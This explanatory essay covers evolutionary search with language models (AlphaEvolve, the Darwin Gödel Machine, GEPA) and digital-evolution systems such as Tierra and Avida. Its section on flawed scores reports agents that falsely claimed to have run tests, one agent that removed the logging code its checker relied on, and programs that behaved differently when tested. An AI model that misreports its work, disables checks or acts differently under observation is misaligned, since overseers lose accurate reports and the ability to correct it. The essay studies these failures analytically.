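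A language model trained on a lot of code can propose more sensible changes. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used one as the mutation step of an evolutionary algorithm. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that the model was trained on past changes to code, each paired with a programmer's short message describing it. To mutate a program, the search picked a generic message at random from a fixed list, and the model edited the code to match. MAP-Elites selected which programs to keep, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that each built a walking robot in a simulated world that was not in the model's training data.

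A language model can also perform crossover. The search puts several parent programs in the prompt, and the model writes a similar one. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) tried this on the same kind of robot with a six-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, and about 30% of the children were valid.

Better edits improve the transmission term in the Price equation. The children of good candidates lose less fitness relative to their parents than they would under blind mutation, and may even be fitter than their parents on average. Living things have no close equivalent, since their mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful.

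The drawback is that the model's tendencies bias the search. Lehman and colleagues wanted edits like those a human programmer would make, which helps only where programmers' habits suit the problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, give an example from the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Language models often write out a set of positions from scratch, at least in their first answer, when it would be better to extend an arrangement that mathematicians already know. If every proposal starts from the same unpromising approach, selection has little useful variation to act on.

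FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. It evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a fairly small model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. With fewer candidates to test, AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each, whereas FunSearch had to score a candidate within 20 minutes on one processor.

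### AlphaEvolve step by step

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that scores any version of the program. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add background, such as equations or research papers.
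3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of the lines to find and the lines to put in their place. The system applies them to the parent to make a child.
4. The scoring function runs the child. Quick tests come first, and only children that do well on them go on to slower ones.
5. The child enters the database with its scores, and may later become a parent itself.

In one illustration, the program being improved trains an image classifier that reaches 86.2% accuracy. The prompt also contains an earlier version that reached 79.6%. The language model replies that the network is too small, doubles the number of its main building blocks from three to six, and changes the training method. The evaluator then trains the new network and scores it on its measured performance, regardless of the model's argument for the change.

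AlphaEvolve's database combined ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", which are separate populations that evolve side by side. Both keep the search from filling up with copies of one program. AlphaEvolve also varied its proposals by using two models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional better ones, and it could randomly change the wording of the prompt.

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. They also used it on Google's computing systems, where a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, by Google's measurements. Another improvement cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that had proposed the edits.

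To find out how much evolution contributed, the researchers fixed step 1 so that the model always saw the original program. This version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the kissing problem with the same amount of computing.

### The record for 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, though his method needs more additions. Since a 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, using it at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the schoolbook method.

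AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of 49. Saving one multiplication matters because larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns allows five rounds of splitting into 4×4 blocks, which takes 48⁵ or about 255 million multiplications, compared with 49⁵ or about 282 million. This is nearly 10% fewer, not counting additions.

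Each candidate in this search was a program that looked for a multiplication method by gradient descent from random starting numbers. Its score combined the fewest multiplications it reached with the share of starts that reached that number. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half, so that an approximate method could not pass as exact. After 15 mutations, selection had produced a program that found the answer by gradient descent with added random noise and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or a half.

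Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first to reach 48 multiplications in this setting, but a similar result by Igor Kaporin had appeared about six months earlier, in November 2024. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention it in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). In that paper they rewrote AlphaEvolve's method using only fractions. The new version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, and for these an earlier DeepMind system had already found a method with 47 multiplications. Dumas and his colleagues later reduced the rounding errors, without adding multiplications, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026).

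*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports new records for 79 other matrix sizes from a different kind of search, including a way to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix in 115 multiplications. Its program moves from one correct method to another by small algebraic changes, so no step can produce a broken candidate. On problems that allow such moves, a language model largely loses its main advantage over random mutation, which is that it produces fewer broken candidates.

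### Agents that edit their own code

In AlphaEvolve, other software edits the candidate programs, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the candidates are coding agents that edit their own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

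Each coding agent is a language model plus code that gives it tools and organises its work. The model stays fixed, and only the code evolves. A run begins with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its code to make a child.

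The child then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to a larger set, and the strongest agents get the most thorough test. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls as it has more working children, but it never reaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, with a separate run on each.

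| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set was to be expected, because the agent was picked for having the highest of many noisy scores and some of its lead was probably luck. It still solved more than twice as many tasks as its ancestor. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

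Many of the new features would be familiar to a software engineer. The ancestor had to open a whole file, but the evolved agents could view selected lines. They could also replace a particular piece of text without rewriting everything around it. They made several attempts at a task, took account of earlier attempts, and used another model to choose the best result.

Two further experiments removed parts of the design. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so improvements to the children did not make the editor any better. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change handicapped every later version. The full system scored higher than either of these on both benchmarks.

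The archive helped because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only its top scorer would have discarded them. Lehman and Stanley's harder maze posed the same difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this system, including the language model, the starting agent, the tasks, and the rules for keeping agents and picking parents. Every agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit and could change only its own Python code. The researchers also assumed that agents better at programming tasks would be better at improving themselves. This is plausible, since self-improvement here is a programming task, but the benchmarks do not test it directly.

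Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants). This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test score is, because a mediocre programmer can still have descendants that program well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, without waiting for the next generation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. That gives a lineage more influence over how its members vary, though it does not by itself let them set the criteria for success.

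### Evolving prompts

An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions that the language model receives. Prompts are easy to evolve because nearly any rewording of a prompt is still a valid prompt. Promptbreeder, an early system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite prompts and keeps the ones that lead to better answers. It also evolves the instructions that the model follows when rewriting prompts.

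GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) makes more use of each attempt by recording what an agent did on a few tasks, including its reasoning and tool outputs (*GEPA*, 2025). A language model reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong, and proposes a better prompt, which the system then tests. GEPA chooses parent prompts from the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every task. A prompt that is mediocre on average can stay in this set if it does unusually well on some kind of task, and the system can combine its lessons with those of other prompts.

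The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's parameters according to how well its attempts score. GRPO had 24,000 attempts to learn from, but GEPA learned much faster and finished with a higher score. GEPA also outperformed MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

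Evolving prompts was probably faster because GRPO reduces each attempt to a score, while a written record can show that the agent misread a question or called the wrong tool. Changing one sentence of the prompt may fix that fault wherever it occurs. The result does not show that evolving prompts is generally better than reinforcement learning. Further training can give a model new abilities, while a prompt can draw only on those it already has.

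### Comparisons with repeated sampling

A language model can solve hard problems without evolution if it gets enough attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), one open-source method solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite on a single attempt. When it was allowed up to 250 independent attempts per task, it produced at least one correct solution for 56% of the tasks. The correct solution still has to be identified, but the scoring function used in an evolutionary search can do this for independent attempts too. A fair test of evolution is therefore whether it does better than repeated sampling on the same budget.

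Gideoni and colleagues ran this test on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for models from the same family. The simplest alternative was to generate many independent programs with a model and keep the best. It beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five.

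A slightly more complex alternative worked in rounds, showing the model a few randomly chosen programs that had run successfully in the previous round. It beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. This method has variation and a kind of heredity, since new programs build on old ones. But any program that runs can become a parent, and the score is used only to choose the winner at the end.

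ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could easily have been slightly different. But the same pattern appeared on other kinds of task. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems. In ten machine-learning competitions, the method that worked in rounds beat an evolutionary system designed for such contests six times. Independent sampling matched or beat that system only twice, so building on earlier programs did help there.

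How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. The system reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

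They also used the methods to design agents for answering AIME questions. Each candidate took only a small test, so luck strongly influenced which one won. The winners' scores dropped by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly before choosing, plain sampling found an agent about as good as a vote among ten answers. These results are a reason for caution about any evolved agent, including those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues did not compare with repeated sampling at equal cost.

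These results are hard to reconcile with AlphaEvolve's own test, in which removing evolution clearly worsened performance. The number of steps a solution needs may explain the difference. Suppose an answer requires two separate improvements, and the model proposes each once in 100 attempts. Finding both in a single reply takes about 10,000 attempts on average. If the first can be saved and built on, the search takes about 200. But if the model can write the whole answer in one go, saving intermediate steps gains nothing. AlphaEvolve's program for finding the 48-multiplication method took 15 mutations, which suggests that saving intermediate steps helped.

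The kissing problem in 11 dimensions may be another example. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while none of the $20 searches got past 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Comparisons between evolutionary systems cannot isolate it either. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and another rival on six of nine problems at equal budgets, which is evidence about how to design such systems rather than whether they are needed.

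### Who sets the score and picks the parents

The later study *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection. In the terms used here it is closer to breeding, since the user normally supplies the scoring function. Writing a good scoring function can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

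| | What evolves | What writes the changes | What sets the score | What picks the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program | A separate language model | The user's scoring function | Fixed rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's code | The parent agent | Programming tasks chosen by people | Fixed rules |
| GEPA | A prompt | A language model that reads the records | Tasks chosen by people | Fixed rules |

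Selection in these systems can increase behavioural autonomy when the score rewards it. In a SWE-bench task, an agent has to repair a software fault and decide for itself which files to read, what to change and when to try again. Agents that do this well score higher and have more children, and the evolved agents became better at checking and revising their own work. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is more like NASA's antenna than an autonomous agent, because it is a formula of a few lines that ranks machines for the next job.

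Reproductive autonomy is harder to judge. A parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes its child's code. The archive excludes agents that have lost the ability to edit code, so the system selects for the ability to produce a successor as well as for high scores. But the surrounding program decides when an agent reproduces and whether its child survives, using rules that the agent cannot edit.

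The agents do not maintain themselves either. They depend on a language model that a company runs on its own computers, and on researchers who pay for every call to it. One SWE-bench run lasts about two weeks, and every lineage in the archive stops when the money or time runs out.

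## What evolves when the score is flawed or absent

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine copy whatever scores well, so they work only if the score describes what people wanted, and it often doesn't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In many of these, the winners scored highly without doing the intended task.

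### High scores without the intended result

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Their bodies were connected blocks, and a small neural network moved the joints. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

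GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one trial it had to repair a program that sometimes sorted lists wrongly, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Programs scored higher when they put less stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero,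 and the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

These shortcuts were easier to reach than the intended solutions. A creature needs limbs and a controller that moves them in a useful order to walk, but it only needs to be tall to fall. There are probably also many more ways to make a sorting program return nothing than to make it sort correctly.

A stronger search is more likely to find such a shortcut. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the score. A search that tests 1,000 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a search that tests a million is almost certain to. If such a candidate outscores all those that don't exploit the flaw, strong selection soon fills the population with its copies, and any candidate that was close to a real solution disappears. A long search may also run out of real improvements, and then only exploiting a flaw can raise the score.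 One evolutionary search for lens designs beat the best results of an earlier method by a factor of two, but its winning design included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

A candidate can exploit a flawed score without understanding it or intending to cheat. When an edit made the sorting program return an empty list, the program got full marks on the tests, and GenProg copied it.

In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with the correct answers, stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. A scheming program would have gained no advantage over its rivals this way, and selection could no longer favour any program over another.

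Correcting a score can introduce a new flaw. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. They scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. The GenProg researchers, however, eventually got working repairs by changing the scores and banning certain actions.

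We can't judge from the collection how often this happens, because its organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think evolving programs probably surprise people most often when researchers select for something other than what they intended.

Flawed scores remain a problem when language models write the changes. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues found that some coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers tried to evolve this fault away with a score that relied on special markers, logged whenever an agent really used a tool. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could no longer detect false claims, so it gave the agent a perfect score, but the fault remained. Here a language model that had read the instructions wrote the edit, so one can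 ask what the model was aiming at, but selection would favour the edit whatever the answer.

### Tierra: competition without a score

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to see what would evolve if nobody set a goal or scored progress towards it. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that when a simulator does the selecting and copying, "such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection". In his system, Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. They run on a simulated computer with its own instruction set, partly so that evolved programs can't spread to real machines as computer viruses do.

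Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which could only copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, subtracted to get its length, reserved a block of memory that size, and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The system then gave the copy its own processor, and all the programs took turns running briefly. When programs filled 80% of the memory, at about 375 programs, the system began deleting them, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Variation came from random bit flips, most of which happened during copying.

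Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Tierran programs find a piece of code by searching for a pattern that marks it. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. A one-bit mutation changed 1100 to 1110, so the mutant treated the start of its copying routine as the end of the program. It measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those.

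The short offspring had no copying routine, so it could not reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting each other, and they could still read and run each other's code. When the offspring searched for a copying routine, it found and used one in a neighbour up to a few hundred instructions away.

Open competition here favoured a loss of reproductive autonomy. The parasite had 44% fewer instructions to copy than its host, so it could reproduce faster when both received equal slices of time. It relied on the host's copying routine and harmed the host only by competing with it. The parasite's advantage lasted only while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to use it, so they made errors and died, and the hosts recovered.

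Other kinds of program followed:

| Program | Instructions | Can it reproduce alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Yes |
| First parasite | 45 | No: it runs a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Yes |
| Parasite that gets round the resistance | 51 | No |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Yes, and it also uses parasites' processors |
| Social program | 61 | No: it needs a similar program beside it |

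When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its location and length with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray found that hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction, so for a while programs that could reproduce alone prevailed. But once the memory was full of close relatives, social programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats as short as 27 instructions then invaded the groups.

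So Tierra favoured dependence only when a program could use a neighbour's machinery without penalty and carrying its own put it at a disadvantage. Ray could change the size of that disadvantage by changing how the system shared out processor time. Equal slices favoured short programs. When he removed this bias by making the slices proportional to length, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over in several long runs.

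### Avida: rewards in a world of self-copying programs

Avida, a later system, is partway between Tierra and an evolutionary algorithm. Its programs copy themselves and compete for space, but the experimenters give extra running time to those that can do certain calculations. By default, a program in Avida cannot run another's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complicated organs such as the eye evolve through simpler stages that are themselves useful. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not calculate. The researchers rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions. The two easiest each doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together,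 so a program that performed all nine would run about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida has only one built-in logic operation, and computing EQU takes at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, not counting any for reproduction.

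When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, although they tried more genomes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, and 124 of these populations (34%) evolved EQU. The difference between 34% and 46% could be due to chance. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

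The researchers found out why by tracing every ancestor of the first program to perform EQU in one population. The program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. A single mutation completed EQU, but earlier selection had already assembled most of what it needed.

Some mutations on the path to EQU lowered fitness. In that population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the program that performed EQU, the program could no longer do so. EQU also depended on a harmful mutation in each of two other populations. A search that kept only improvements would have rejected all three mutations.

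These results qualify Ray's remark about artificial selection. The experimenters chose the rewards, but the 23 populations arrived at EQU in 23 different ways, using from 17 to 43 essential instructions. However, EQU was on the experimenters' list from the start. They also had to reward intermediate steps, which is easier when one knows what the steps might be.

In another Avida experiment, Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always gave programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test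 and then reproduced quickly outside it.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards a 50% chance of getting the benefit. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring programs in the normal environment and deleting any that reproduced faster than their ancestors.

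Some mutants happened to stop reproducing when they received particular inputs, and the test deleted their competitors. As in GenProg, this required no awareness of the test. Conditional behaviour can therefore evolve because it gets past a check, if the check differs from normal conditions in a way a program can detect.

### Self-replicating programs from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers began with programs that could already reproduce, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random code and no score. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, and ran them in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the rest do nothing.

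In each round the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program for a limited number of steps, and separates the halves. Code and data share the same space, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. A self-replicator is a program that reliably overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. When one takes over, the soup fills with similar strings, which the researchers could detect because the soup then compresses into a much smaller file.

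They ran four versions of the experiment 1,000 times each:

| Experiment | Runs in which self-replicators took over |
|---|---|
| 16,000 rounds with a low rate of random mutation | 40% |
| 16,000 rounds with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairing | About 50% |
| 128 rounds from a random start | 0.3% |
| 128 rounds with one hand-written self-replicator added | 22% |

The short runs tested whether self-replicators had been present from the start. A hand-written self-replicator took over in 22% of runs, so if 14 of the 1,000 short runs had started with one, about three takeovers would be expected. Three occurred, far too few to explain a 40% takeover rate. Removing mutation also did not reduce the number of takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

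Members of the same Google team have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-replicator as soon as it appears, whether or not it goes on to take over. It runs a program against random partners through five successive copies and checks how many of the 64 bytes survive. With this detector they could compare interacting programs with random strings that never interact:

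- In the soup, the first self-replicator appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average.
- Drawing whole strings at random, with every byte equally likely, took 29 million.
- Drawing strings in which half the bytes were instructions took 450,000.
- Adding one further byte value, which helps a program point to the correct place in its partner, reduced this to 94,000.

Part of this advantage comes from people's knowledge of which mix of bytes to use. The soup, which begins with all 256 byte values equally common, did better than random draws with that same mix. A fresh random string also changes far more bytes than one interaction does. When the random search changed only one byte in 50 at a time, it needed 200 million programs with all byte values equally likely. With the best mix it needed 520,000, still about a tenth of the soup's figure. So interaction is not especially good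 at finding self-replicators, although random search beats it only with a well-chosen mix of bytes.

The takeover requires programs to interact, because a self-replicator spreads by copying itself into other programs. Knierim and colleagues also ran a test in which they cancelled interactions that assembled longer pieces of code from pieces copied earlier. Self-replicators still appeared but did not take over.

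Whether self-replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. Nor did any arise in a variant where 25 bytes were enough. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest self-replicator has much to do with how often one appears.

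Natural selection explains why a self-replicator spreads once it exists, but it can't explain how the first one arose, because it needs variants that already leave copies resembling themselves. Selection then favours a limited kind of reproductive autonomy, in which a program carries its own copying code but still relies on the system to run it and supply partners. Such a program need not have behavioural autonomy. A typical self-replicator in BFF is a short loop that copies one byte, moves to the next and repeats, whatever its partner contains.

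### Why these worlds stop producing novelty

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution and have had great difficulty reproducing it in a computer. Digital worlds typically have an eventful early period and then produce mostly variations on what they already contain. Tim Taylor's thesis *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999) treated open-ended evolution as a central problem and introduced Cosmos, a system related to Tierra that can run several thousand self-reproducing programs.

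Whether evolution in an artificial world has stalled depends partly on what counts as new. Over several days, Tierra produced more than 29,000 distinct self-replicating programs of over 300 lengths. The list of new strategies is much shorter: parasites, resistance, hyper-parasites, social programs and cheats.

The environment may be too simple. If programs succeed mainly by copying themselves with little computation, they improve until they have nothing more to remove. In runs of Tierra that favoured short programs, the ancestor's 80 instructions shrank to as few as 22, and the steps needed to reproduce fell from 839 to 146. Other runs stalled at 27 or 30 instructions, presumably because every small change from there made things worse. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw something similar in Forth, where very short self-replicators tended to be very stable. In one, the only instruction that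 changed over time was one whose exact value made no difference.

Avida has a richer environment, but its list of rewards is finite. In the line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced, the genome changed in 344 steps. From step 306 onwards, its members performed all nine rewarded functions and could gain only by reproducing more efficiently. Adding a tenth function would give them something else to evolve, but the novelty would then come from the experimenter.

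Selection can also reduce the variation it depends on. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less has fitter offspring in the short run. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs could evolve their own mutation rate. The researchers expected this to speed up adaptation, but the programs evolved to stop mutating, and adaptation suffered in the long run. Evolving programs also tend to fill up with junk code for a related reason. A mutation in junk code does no damage, so programs with a lot of junk have more unharmed offspring, but their behaviour also changes less often.

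Another possible explanation is that these worlds lack something living things use to combine innovations. Knierim and colleagues still think that recombination and gene transfer between unrelated organisms matter a great deal in biology, but they no longer consider BFF's interactions a good model of either. They regard finding a better model as an open problem.

Ray expected other organisms to be the best source of novelty, since each new adaptation changes what the others have to cope with. The early history of Tierra supports this, as do experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues with simulated Z80 processors, an old computer chip. The first self-replicators in those experiments copied themselves clumsily and often formed communities of several kinds. More capable ones, which used a built-in instruction to copy whole blocks of memory, later replaced them. But a contest between opponents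 can also reach a stable state or cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new winner losing to an older strategy.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a long contest of this kind in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s. Two or more programs, called warriors, share one memory, and each tries to be the last one running by making the others crash. The warriors' code is stored in that memory too, so they can overwrite each other's code and their own. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image of species that must keep evolving because their enemies do.

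In Kumar and colleagues' system, a language model writes and modifies the warriors. Each round evolves a new warrior to compete against all the earlier ones, so beating only the latest champion is not enough. This kept improvement going for longer, and over many rounds the warriors became better all-round fighters, including against human-written warriors that were not used in the search. But warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike.

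The warriors may converge because one that has to beat every kind of opponent needs a general strategy, and Core War may have only a few good ones. The language model may also contribute, because it tends to write code in the same ways in every run. As in AlphaEvolve, selection here is closer to breeding than it is in Tierra, because the warriors fight for themselves but do not reproduce.

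## When natural selection favours autonomy in living things

Tierra's parasites lost the ability to copy themselves and reproduced faster as a result. Living things gain and lose abilities in the same way, depending on whether the benefits outweigh the disadvantages where they live. Biologists have the best evidence about behavioural autonomy, because they can breed animals for dozens of generations under chosen conditions and see whether they become better at learning.

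### When flexible behaviour pays

Godfrey-Smith made the general case in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book. The chapter introduces the "environmental complexity thesis", which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. One built-in response is enough if conditions never vary, but when they do, an organism that can tell them apart and act accordingly has an advantage.

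Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, extends the thesis beyond animals with brains to bacteria. Microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins encoded in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, although Lyon warns that this number is not always a reliable guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

One objection is that nervous systems may have evolved first to coordinate the parts of a many-celled body, and only later to deal with the outside world. In *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith responds to this and other criticisms. He still sees value in the thesis, but he regrets tying it to a broader contrast between explaining a system by factors outside it and explaining it by factors inside it.

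A changing environment does not by itself make learning worthwhile. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. Selection can make the best action innate if it stays the same for many generations, and experience is useless if the best action changes from one moment to the next. Learning is most useful when the parents' environment poorly predicts their offspring's, but an individual's early experience predicts the rest of its life well. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports broad agreement among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial.

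Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two fruits, one good and one bad. A fixed response is right with probability q. A flexible one is right with probability a but has a cost k, measured in the same units. Flexibility wins when

a − k > q

With a = 0.95 and k = 0.08, the flexible animal scores 0.87. It does worse than a fixed response that is right 90% of the time and better than one that is right 60% of the time.

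How high a is depends on how long the animal can use what it learns. If its first choice is a guess and all later ones are right, a is (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95 over ten choices. Over only two choices, a is 0.75, and the score after the 0.08 deduction is 0.67. If the good fruit changes at random between choices, a is 0.5, so the learner scores 0.42 and does worse than an animal that guesses without the deduction and scores 0.5.

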